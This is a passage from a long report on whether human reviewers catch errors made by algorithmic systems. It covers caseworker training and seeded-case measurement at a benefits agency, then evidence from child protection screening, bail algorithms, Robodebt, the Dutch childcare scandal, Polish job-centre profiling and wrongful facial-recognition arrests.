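| Selection | 5 | 20* settled claims | No output shown | 14* right |
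| Task without the model | 14, including 4* on the rules | 40* settled claims | No output shown | 16* of the last 20 right |
| Failure modes | 8, including 2* on AI and the catalogue | 24* chosen flags | 12* (50%) | Knows the check and the action for each of the five entries |
| Practice with immediate feedback | 25 | 100* random flags | About 30 (30%) | Completes all files |
| Test, main part | 25 | 100* new random flags | About 30 (30%) | Catch rate at least 60%*, false override rate at most 10%* |
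| Test, rare failures | 3 | 12* chosen flags | 6* (50%) | Right action on 10* |
| Supervised work | 10 | 40* live flags | About 12 expected (30%) | Gives a documentary reason for every decision |
| Monthly practice without the model | 2.5 | 10* settled claims | No output shown | 21* of 30 right each quarter |

Trainers should tell caseworkers that half the flags in the failure-mode exercise are mistaken. A trainee who narrowly fails the test twice should get more practice on the type of file she got wrong. If she then fails again, the agency should give her other work.

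The initial programme takes 75 hours, excluding selection and supervised work. A fifteen-minute review costs £20, so the programme uses £6,000 of each caseworker's time, plus the cost of trainers and file preparation. A caseworker sees about 30 mistaken flags a month. If training raises her catch rate by ten percentage points, she prevents three more wrongful suspensions a month, worth £3,000 in total. The programme would then recover the cost of her time in two months, if her false override rate doesn't rise.

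The agency should also require refresher training when any of the following happens:

- Twelve months* have passed since the caseworker's last test. She takes it again with new files.
- She has been away from reviewing for three months*. She completes 20* settled claims without the model and 20* random flags before she works alone.
- The agency changes the model, a data source, a benefit rule or the catalogue. She practises on four* files for each new or altered entry before the change takes effect.
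- Checks over a quarter put her catch rate below 50%* or her false override rate above 15%*. She returns to practice with immediate feedback.
- She misses the quarterly mark for claims without the model. She repeats the unaided exercises.

If several caseworkers fall below the same mark at once, the agency should first look for a shared cause, such as a heavier caseload or a new kind of error in the model. If the cause is a heavier caseload, more training won't give them the time they need to phone an employer.

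The agency should revise the starred numbers as results come in. If trainees stop improving after 60 of the 100 practice flags, it can drop the other 40 and save ten hours per person. If people who pass the test catch far fewer mistakes in live work than on the test, the practice files are probably too easy or too old, and the agency should replace them with recent ones.

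## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

A caseworker who passed her test in June may be approving mistaken flags by December, when the files have become routine and nobody checks her decisions. The benefits agency therefore has to measure her accuracy on live cases too. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that, like any other, an organisation has to validate in the actual workflow.

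### Why the override rate misleads

Careful reviewers can have the same override rate as people who overturn flags at random, as the earlier example of two teams showed. Suppose a caseworker reviewing the original 600 flags catches 50% of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 10% of the correct flags. The caseworker overturns 156 flags, or 26%, and corrects 120 mistakes. Someone who overturns 26% of the flags at random corrects only about 62.

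The rate can also change while the reviewer's work stays the same. Suppose engineers fix the back-wages fault, which leaves 140 mistaken flags and 360 correct ones. If the first caseworker works exactly as before, she now changes 106 of 500 outputs, or 21%, and her manager might think she has become complacent.

If an agency knows roughly how many outputs are wrong, a very low override rate can show that reviewers are missing errors, because they can't correct more mistakes than the number of outputs they change. But even a high override rate can't show that they changed the right outputs.

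### Skill and readiness to intervene

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to reviewers. The theory separates how well a reviewer can detect errors (sensitivity) from her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives (response bias).

Imagine that each file gives the caseworker some amount of evidence that the flag is mistaken. Mistaken flags give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap. She overturns a flag when the evidence passes her threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

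- *d′* = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)
- *c* = −0.5 × [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)]

For the agency, *H* is the catch rate and *F* is the false override rate. Z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so Z(0.6) is 0.25 and Z(0.1) is −1.28. A caseworker with a 60% catch rate and a 10% false override rate therefore has a *d′* of about 1.5 and a *c* of about 0.5. The positive *c* means she is reluctant to overturn flags.

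The table applies this to the agency's current 400 flags a month, of which 120 are mistaken. The last column uses the invented prices and leaves out the cost of the reviews.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | False override rate | *d′* | *c* | Decisions correct | Gain over suspending everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to overturn | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 81% | £60,800 |
| Equally skilled, readier to overturn | 80% | 24% | 1.5 | −0.1 | 77% | £69,100 |
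| Overturn at random | 26% | 26% | 0 | 0.6 | 60% | £2,100 |
| Confirm every flag | 0% | 0% | – | – | 70% | £0 |

The team that overturns flags more readily makes more errors but does less harm. According to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, plain accuracy mixes up how well people distinguish two kinds of case with how cautiously they respond. In this model, the reluctant team overturns a flag only if the chance that it is mistaken is at least 49%, but the threshold should be 29% given the prices the agency assigns to the two errors. Managers could gain about £8,000 a month by explaining the rule better. If reviewers were poor at distinguishing the cases (a low *d′*), the same instruction would mostly replace one kind of error with the other.

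The formulas assume that the evidence follows two normal curves of equal width. Real files will fit this assumption only roughly, so the agency should always report the two underlying rates as well. Langer and colleagues add that reviewers can look for unfair outputs in the same way, but only after the organisation has chosen a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can say which interventions were right.

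Benk and Miller's experiment shows that measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in people's thresholds. They asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, with or without help from an AI that was 70% accurate. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who received the AI's recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence. Knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but did not affect the threshold. The word task is very different from reviewing benefit claims, and each person judged only 20 sets.

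### Writing and hiding seeded cases

To calculate either rate, the agency needs cases whose correct answers it already knows. It can place these among the real work, which is called seeding, even in a busy service. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, researchers inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workflow of an urban hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

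The best test case starts from a settled claim that the model flagged by mistake. The agency changes the name, dates and other identifying details, and two investigators then decide the claim separately to confirm that the flag was wrong. They may find that the model was right to flag it. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers of computer-chip code and found that six of its 120 supposedly faulty designs worked correctly. Those six accounted for half of the faults that the models had apparently missed.

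The seeds must include correct flags, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by overturning everything. GPT-4.1, one of the models Mahmud tested, missed only 1.8% of the faulty designs but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers gave AI reviewers one clean copy of each scientific paper and three copies with planted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant. They spread twelve errors over the three copies so that no copy had unrealistically many.

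Subtle errors are harder to write. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in psychology papers and found that the first set was too basic to challenge AI models. To make harder ones, they had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. In one paper, they removed the sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. The agency could similarly leave out the employer's letter about back wages, and the right answer would then be "get more evidence".

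An error should count as caught only if the caseworker gives the right reason. One model in Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The agency can easily check the reason, because its caseworkers already choose one from a list.

A seeded case must not affect anyone's benefits. The claimant should be fictitious, and the software must block any letter or payment that the decision would normally trigger. If the file contains an employer's phone number, someone on the test staff should answer it. The agency should never plant an error in a real claimant's live record, because if the caseworker missed it, that person's benefits would be wrongly suspended. Real claimants may wait a little longer while caseworkers review seeded cases, but their payments continue in the meantime.

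Caseworkers should know that the agency plants test files among their cases, but not which files are tests. Test files need ordinary reference numbers and should arrive through the normal queue at irregular times. After a caseworker decides a test file, she sees the answer, which gives her some practice. The agency then has to retire that file before she describes it to her colleagues.

### How many seeds the agency needs

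If the team catches 30 of 50 seeded mistakes, its estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. So the agency can't distinguish a team that catches half of all mistakes from one that catches 70%. To narrow the margin to ±5 percentage points, it would need about 370 seeded mistakes (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05²). Reviewing them would take more than 92 hours, almost the team's entire month.

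Spread over a year, 370 seeded cases come to 31 a month, which take less than eight hours to review. Each of the four caseworkers would review about 93 a year, enough to estimate her catch rate to within ten percentage points. The agency also needs about 140 correct flags a year to measure a 10% false override rate to within five percentage points.

Seeding is better at detecting a sharp fall in the catch rate than a slow decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, the agency would need about 385 seeded mistakes before the fall and 385 after it. For a fall from 60% to 30%, it would need only about 40 before and 40 after.

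### Rare mistakes

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people become much worse at spotting something when it seldom appears. Participants who searched cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Some of these misses may have been hasty key presses, because participants in a later experiment caught many of their mistakes when they could correct their last answer.

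The effect may be stronger for a rare type of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players were not professional screeners and had little to lose.

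Passengers rarely carry weapons, so airports test baggage screeners with false threats. Software adds the image of a gun or knife to the X-ray of a real bag, and after the screener responds, a message reveals that the threat was artificial. Screeners then see threats far more often than passengers carry them, and supervisors can calculate the share of false threats each screener catches.

At the benefits agency, 30% of flags are mistaken, but merged identities occur in only one flag in 200, and overpayments in only about 2% of unflagged claims. A caseworker who reviews a sample of 50 unflagged claims each month will have about one overpayment to find. If the agency adds five seeded overpayments, she will have about six to find among 55 claims. She will probably look harder, so the catch rate on those seeds applies only while the agency keeps seeding. An agency that seeds heavily for one month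 and then stops will overestimate how well its staff do for the rest of the year.

### Are seeded errors too easy?

People who plant errors may choose ones that are easier to spot than those a system makes by itself. Several studies from 2026 support this objection, but none measures how often human reviewers miss each kind.

In the cleanest comparison, Mahmud's AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) and 9 of 504 seeded ones (1.8%) on the same 42 chip designs. He suggests this is because a seeded fault often changes one visible symbol, while a real one is embedded in code that looks right throughout.

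Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a far larger gap between seeded and real bugs. They scored AI code reviewers from 0 to 1, combining the share of bugs found with the share of reports that were right. The best model scored 0.847 on seeded bugs and 0.066 on real ones. Much of the gap probably comes from length, because the real code changes had a median of 117 lines, compared with five for the seeded ones.

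The human evidence comes from *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), a study of 917 programming students. Students' first response to faulty AI-written code succeeded 89.92% of the time when the researchers' software had planted the bug, and 51.16% of the time when the fault had arisen naturally. Because students saw which tests had failed, the study measures whether they could repair errors, not whether they could detect them. The software planted bugs only in code that already worked, so the researchers don't treat the two rates as a fair comparison of difficulty.

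The catch rate also depends on the kind of error seeded. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI model check financial briefs against company filings. It caught 89% of the seeded errors in which a figure was copied from the wrong company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds, such as transposed digits. An agency could raise its reported catch rate just by planting more errors that are easy to catch.

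Seeded cases are still useful for tracking change if the mix of difficulty stays the same from quarter to quarter. But caseworkers' catch rate on seeded cases is probably higher than their catch rate on real mistakes. The agency can check this by measuring the rate for real mistakes with another method and comparing the two.

### Other measures

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
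|---|---|---|
| Blind re-review | Both error rates on natural mistakes | Mistakes that leave no sign in the file |
| Outcome follow-up | Whether decisions proved right, and what harm followed | How reviewers are doing now |
| Time per case | That a review was too short to be real | That a longer review was any good |
| Differences between reviewers | That people apply different rules or thresholds | Who is right |
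| Random withholding of the output | How far the output changes decisions | Whether the changes are improvements, unless someone finds the right answers |

In a blind re-review, an investigator decides a random sample of closed files without seeing the model's output or the caseworker's decision. This is the best check on seeding, but the investigator's errors distort it. Suppose a caseworker's true catch rate is 60% and her false override rate is 10%, while the investigator is wrong about one file in ten, independently of her. The agency would then calculate a catch rate of only 50%, partly because it would count some correct outputs as errors she missed. A third person should settle any disagreement before the agency counts it against the caseworker.

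Outcome follow-up checks reviewers' decisions against later events, such as an employer's corrected record or a successful appeal. It includes facts that nobody could have found in the file, such as an eviction after a wrongful suspension. The agency has to follow a random sample because people who appeal are not typical. It may wait months for the results.

Time per case is easy to record and can expose an impossible workload, as with the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each refusal. It is otherwise a weak measure of whether reviewers catch errors. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who got only a recommendation, but were not significantly more accurate.

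What the reviewer looked at is more informative. Lijo told his AI reviewer that 3% of the briefs were wrong when 30% were. It checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did when given the true rate, and it let an error through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. Whenever it missed an error, it had not looked up a figure that would have exposed the problem. People may behave differently, but the agency can easily log whether a caseworker opened the payslip before she suspended a claim.

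Comparing reviewers' override rates works only if the agency assigns files at random. If caseworkers each review 100 flagged files and override 26% on average, their individual rates will usually fall between 17% and 35% by chance. If one overrides 10% and another 40%, claimants' payments depend on who opens the file. The comparison can't show which caseworker is right, and caseworkers who agree may all be making the same mistake.

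Finally, the agency can withhold the model's output from caseworkers on a random tenth of files. If they suspend 95% of flagged claims when they see the flag and 70% when they don't, the flag is changing many of their decisions. To find out whether it helps, investigators have to settle files from both groups without knowing which group each file came from. Lijo recommends reporting the time saved and the number of extra errors, then dividing the first by the second. Suppose the output saves five minutes per file but leads to ten more wrong decisions per 100 files. The agency saves 50 minutes, or about £67 of staff time, for each extra error. Even the cheaper kind of error costs it £400, so it should stop showing the output. To detect a difference of ten errors per 100 files, it would need about 280 settled files in each group.

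### Signs that review has become a formality

A legal commentary on Mondaq distinguishes a control that a policy promises from the mechanism that carries it out, and both of these from evidence that the mechanism worked. An approval record may show that someone approved an output without showing what she saw or whether she evaluated it independently. The agency should investigate if it finds any of these signs:

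- caseworkers overturn mistaken and correct seeds at about the same rate, so *d′* is close to zero;
- they change far fewer outputs than blind re-review finds to be wrong;
- they close files without opening the document that would settle the case;
- decisions come in rapid bursts, especially just before a deadline;
- the same reason appears on nearly every file, whatever the evidence;
- nobody reports a fault that the analyst already knows about.

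Most of these patterns can have an innocent explanation. For example, a caseworker may enter a burst of decisions after lunch because she read the files that morning. But if *d′* stays close to zero over a few hundred seeds, caseworkers are adding almost nothing to the accuracy of the decisions, whatever their records look like.

### Deciding what to do

The agency should set its rules for responding to the results before it sees them, because managers who have paid for a model will find reasons to excuse a quarter of poor results. The right response depends on which reviewers miss which errors, and when they miss them.

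| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One caseworker misses seeds that her colleagues catch | Her skill, or her threshold | Retrain her if *d′* is low; explain the rule again if *c* is high |
| Everyone misses the same kind of mistake | Missing evidence or a confusing screen | Redesign the review |
| The catch rate falls in busy weeks | Too little time | Raise the model's threshold to reduce the number of flags |
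| The catch rate is not clearly above the break-even point | Review can't make the model worth using | Stop using the model |

Weak evidence can justify retraining a reviewer, since unnecessary practice does little harm. If a caseworker catches 12 of 24 seeded errors in a quarter, their true catch rate may be anywhere between 31% and 69%, which is enough to justify extra practice but not dismissal.

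The break-even point is calculated from the agency's prices. With 400 flags, a 10% false override rate and no allowance for delay, caseworkers must catch about 23% of the mistaken flags for the model to do more good than harm. If they wrongly overturn 25% of the correct flags, they must catch about 37%. If they catch 12 of 50 seeds, their rate is 24%, just above 23%, but the confidence interval runs from 14% to 37%. The agency should then switch the flags off, because households would be harmed if the true rate were lower. At a 10% false override rate, the team needs to catch at least 18 of 50 before the whole interval lies above 23%, and more than that if blind re-review confirms that the seeds are too easy.

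The compliance officer should be able to stop the model without approval from the managers who bought it. The agency should restart the model only after it has changed something and the team has passed the same test on new files. If retraining or a redesign hasn't raised the catch rate by the following quarter, the agency should reduce the volume of cases or stop using the model rather than schedule another course.

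Good results can justify less review, but only after many checks. If investigators examine a random sample of outputs of one type and find no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number examined. To claim that fewer than 1% are wrong, they need to examine about 300 outputs and find no errors, and they have to start again when the model changes.

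## What review has achieved in public services, courts and policing

Seeded cases and blind re-review would let the benefits agency measure its own caseworkers' performance. The evidence on systems that governments have already used on real people is less systematic. It comes from a software fault that created an accidental experiment, two randomised trials, a public inquiry and several lawsuits. In each case, it is useful to ask what the reviewer could see, what she could change, what she did, and what happened to the people affected.

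### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. In August 2016 the county began giving its screeners a score from 1 to 20 for each call. A model computes the score from county records to estimate how likely a child in the report is to be taken into care or reported again. If the estimated risk of being taken into care is high enough, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", but the screener can still close the call if a supervisor agrees.

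For some time after the launch, a fault made the software read some inputs as zero, so some families received the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores from the correct records and checked whether the screeners had followed the wrong scores.

Screeners often did not follow mistaken scores. They sent investigators on 66% of the calls labelled for mandatory investigation, but on only 57% of those labelled by mistake. They closed the other 43%, even though each closure needed a supervisor's approval. The clearest result was for calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15. Screeners sent investigators on almost 60% of these calls when the correct score was higher than the displayed one, and on about 30% of the rest. The investigations also supported the screeners' judgement. Investigators offered services to more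 than half of the investigated families whose risk the score had understated, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

This is good evidence of useful correction, but it has two weaknesses. First, the "correct" score is only what the model would have produced from the right inputs, and nobody knows whether it was accurate for the child. Second, screeners may not have noticed that any score was wrong. They heard the call and could read the family's records, and a screener who relied mainly on those would make decisions closer to those the correct score supported, without suspecting the displayed one. Screeners did not simply ignore the tool, however. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%.

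The screeners were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They showed no clear tendency to discount these scores, except at the very top of the scale, so a family with an inflated score in the middle range had less protection than a child whose risk the tool had understated. Correcting individual calls also did not expose the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have spotted it if the screen had displayed the inputs, though they might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

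De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the screeners being able to see the original data and having learned to read it before the tool existed. They leave open whether people hired later would do as well, a concern Bainbridge raised about the second generation of operators. Families could not make up for a weak screener by objecting to the score because, as the Pulitzer Center reported, neither they nor their lawyers were allowed to know it.

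### A randomised trial in Colorado

A similar tool from the same lead developer went through a randomised trial in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports on 4,681 children. Teams of about six social workers discussed each call and decided whether to investigate. For a random half of households, they could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. The score used only the family's history, not the new allegation. Managers encouraged the teams to consult the score but did not check whether they did. Before the trial, the teams practised on examples in which following the score would have been wrong.

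The researchers linked the children to hospital records, which neither the social workers nor the tool's developers had seen. There were about 21 later hospital visits for injuries per 100 children in the group without scores and about 15 in the group with scores, a fall of 29%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is roughly 6% to 51%, so the benefit could be modest or very large. The share of children with the most extreme records of harm fell from 1.6% to about 0.5%. Visits for cancer and COVID did not change, which suggests that families were not simply avoiding hospitals.

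Surprisingly, the teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards, and investigators found more injuries among the children they did visit. With the score available, the teams wrote more in their notes about the new allegation, every child in the household and who had custody. This suggests that the score summed up the family's past and left the teams free to think about what it omitted.

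Grimon and Mills also report smaller disparities. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50% to 80%, although none of the four reductions is statistically significant on its own. Among children with low scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child, and this gap closed when teams had the tool. The direction is encouraging, but the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in that comparison may have been as small as 23, which is too few to expect an effect of that size in another county.

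The trial has other limits. The researchers had not planned to restrict the hospital analysis to children referred in the first year, though the result held for the full sample. The trial was also part of a research programme led by the tool's developer. Most importantly for human review, it tested the effect of giving teams an algorithm's scores rather than the effect of adding human review to an algorithm, so Grimon and Mills could only estimate what the algorithm would have done alone. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the teams with scores did about as well or better, but these estimates are imprecise.

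### What nobody can observe about a detained defendant

Bail decisions are harder to study. Judges decide whether to release defendants before trial based partly on whether they are likely to miss court or commit another crime. Researchers can check those predictions only for defendants who were released, because nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

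Court records don't show what detained people would have done if released, so a comparison between a judge and an algorithm can favor either one, depending on what the analyst assumes. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 50 people whom a judge detains. The judge made 50 mistakes if they all would have behaved well, but prevented 50 crimes if they all would have reoffended, and the court's records would be the same in both cases.

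Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, so that every judge sees similar defendants. Out of every 100 defendants, a strict judge releases 60, of whom 9 offend or miss court. A second judge releases 80, of whom 14 do, and a third releases 90, of whom 17 do. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone suggests that about 20 of the 100 would offend or miss court. Researchers can then estimate how many of the people the strict judge detained would have done neither. The method assumes that the judges' cases are comparable and that the trend continues up to a judge who releases everyone.

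*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, covering 1,891 cases in which the judge could release someone on a signature or require cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge also received the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is based on age and criminal record.

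We can estimate how many mistakes the PSA prevents without guessing what any particular person on bail would have done. Suppose each half has 1,000 cases and the judge releases 750 people on a signature in both. Without the PSA, 190 of them commit a crime and 560 don't. With it, 180 do and 570 don't. Random assignment means that each half contains about the same number of people who would offend if released. If ten fewer of them are released with the PSA, ten more must be among those who had to post bail. By the same reasoning, the judge required bail from ten fewer harmless people. In this example, the PSA has therefore prevented 20 mistakes.

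The PSA never decided alone in the trial, so its own accuracy can only be estimated within a range. There is no difference to measure when its recommendation matched the judge's decision, and the outcome is known when it recommended bail but the judge released the person. The uncertainty comes from the 7% to 9% of cases in which it recommended release but the judge required bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about those cases.

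### Judges who override

Angelova and colleagues studied pretrial decisions in a US city from October 2016 onwards, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

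These judges had the authority to disagree with the algorithm, and they could learn things at a hearing that were not in the algorithm's data. Both advantages seemed to help the Allegheny screeners, but they were not enough for most of the judges. Citing an earlier version of the study, Grimon and Mills describe useful discretion as taking account of a defendant's mental health, addiction and finances. Those facts bear on whether someone will turn up to court, and an algorithm working from a criminal record has no access to them.

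In Dane County, seeing the PSA's recommendation made little difference to the judge's decisions. He agreed with it in 70% of cases when he could not see it and 75.5% when he could, and his rate of mistakes did not change. The PSA alone would have made more mistakes than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect on decisions. It found tentative signs that the judge became more lenient towards women and stricter towards men the PSA rated as risky. Both analyses use interim data.

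The results from the two courts seem to conflict, since overrides did harm in one and the judge beat the algorithm in the other. Each system's threshold may explain part of the difference. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Most defendants did not miss court or reoffend, so a stricter rule produces more false alarms even if it ranks people just as well. A less severe version of the PSA might have matched the judge. The trial also covered only one judge, according to Grimon and Mills, and he could have been one of the 10% who do well.

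Overrides also depend on who will take the blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow the algorithm's advice to release someone can expect less blame if the release goes wrong. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* describes a borderline case in Dane County. The prosecution asked for $300 in bail, but the court official called it "a close call" and followed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which favoured release.

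Public pressure can have the opposite effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The judges had the same evidence and formal powers in both periods. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra detentions did little to improve safety.

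### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued debt notices based on averaged annual income, left almost no room for a useful override. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, says 526,000 people received notices. Some borrowed money, used credit cards or emptied their pension savings to pay debts they did not owe. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found in 2023 that the method was neither accurate nor consistent with the law on calculating income.

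The EDPS describes officials who were responsible for validating the notices, while ACS says the system raised debts automatically. Procedures may have changed as the scheme grew from a pilot in 2015. But even a conscientious official could not have done much with the average alone, because it does not show when someone earned the money. She would have needed payslips and a rule that allowed her to prefer them to the average. The inquiry's report, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described a system that could not depart from its fixed business rules.

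Appeals corrected individual debts, but the department went on using the same method for everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals repeatedly rejected the use of averaged income, yet the scheme continued until late 2019. The inquiry recommended a clear path to review, explanations in plain language, and publication of the rules and algorithms for outside experts to examine. One lawyer, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the inquiry's message as a call for a human in the loop, which understates it. Publishing the formula would have let anyone show in an afternoon that it failed for people with irregular work, whereas a reviewer inside the department might have spent years confirming it.

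In the Netherlands, reviewers lacked an explanation as well as the evidence. From 2013 the tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, these officials were not told why an application had scored highly. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official who receives a high-risk file without a reason is likely to look for anything that might justify the score, and cannot tell that citizenship contributed to it.

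The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded that they repay large sums, sometimes a whole year's benefit because of a small paperwork error. Many fell into serious debt, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model was only one cause. Much of the harm also came from harsh repayment rules, which even a better-informed reviewer would have had to apply, and from fraud investigations that began without the model.

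### Poland's override rate

Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, and, unusually, the overrides were counted. The algorithm scored each person partly on a computer-based interview with a clerk. According to HIIG, a German research institute on internet and society, the question about the main obstacle to finding work allowed only 22 fixed answers. About 2% of people received the first profile, 65% the second and 33% the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the profiling excluded many people from employment programmes and deprived them of a right of appeal.

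Clerks had the final say and had just spoken to the person concerned, yet early figures showed that they changed fewer than one result in 100. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that most clerks lacked the time to consider each case and feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

Overrides this rare can have corrected at most one profile in 100. Clerks probably missed more than a few mistakes, because a system that sorts a whole country's unemployed on a few fixed answers is unlikely to be right almost every time. The count may leave out some informal corrections, since a clerk who disagreed with the likely result could have chosen different answers during the interview.

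### Arrests after a face recognition match

In the US facial-recognition cases that have reached the courts, police had a person check the match, but the check added little or nothing. The best-known case is the arrest of Robert Williams by Detroit police. After the search listed his old licence photo as a candidate, police showed a set of photos to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not seen the theft, only the surveillance video, so her choice largely repeated the software's comparison of the same image with the same man.

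Williams's June 2024 settlement with Detroit addressed this. Besides paying him $300,000, the city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. Police need independent evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold such a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to audit every case since 2017 in which police used it to get an arrest warrant. A court can enforce the terms for four years. The audit may be the most valuable part because it covers all of those warrants, including any against people who never sued because they could not prove their innocence or find a lawyer.

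Later cases suggest that a rule on paper is not enough. Several remain allegations, and the defendants may yet offer a different account.

In Reno, a casino's facial recognition software matched a visitor to a man the casino had banned. The visitor had several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photo and a different name. The police officer at the scene rang his supervisor, who told him to make the arrest and use fingerprints to establish the man's identity. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the officer suspected the visitor of conspiring with staff at the licensing office. The police department had no policy on facial recognition. In January 2026 the officer testified that the arrest should never have happened, because nothing corroborated the match. Both officers had trusted the match over the visitor's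 documents.

In Florida, facial recognition listed a man as a possible match to grainy footage from a restaurant over 300 miles from his home. His complaint, described in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, alleges that the officer treated the match as a near-certain identification, ignored a report that the suspect was a regular customer, and left evidence in the man's favour out of the warrant application. If the allegations are true, the judge who signed the warrant was reviewing the match with worse information than the officer had.

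The most informative case comes from North Dakota, where two police forces handled the same match differently. Clearview AI's software linked Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee, to a series of bank thefts. Police in West Fargo reportedly declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated the match, but a detective in neighbouring Fargo obtained a warrant. According to the complaint, as relayed by Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, he had not checked her travel or financial records, which placed her in Tennessee, and had overlooked her neck tattoo, which the suspect lacked. Marshals arrested her in July 2025. By the time prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December, she had lost her home and car. The city has acknowledged investigative errors, but the police deny wrongdoing in the lawsuit, according to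 CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a vendor's article.

If the complaint is accurate, the software, the image and the powers of the police were the same, and the difference was whether anyone insisted on other evidence. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* notes that West Fargo's policy forbids officers to rely exclusively on a match. Florence, Kentucky, had the same rule, yet a detective there arrested a man for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the case after the man showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the man's lawsuit, ruling that an uncorroborated match cannot justify an arrest (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The judge also found that the detective was not immune from liability at this stage. Officers who ignore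 the rule may now have to pay damages personally, which could matter more than the policy did.

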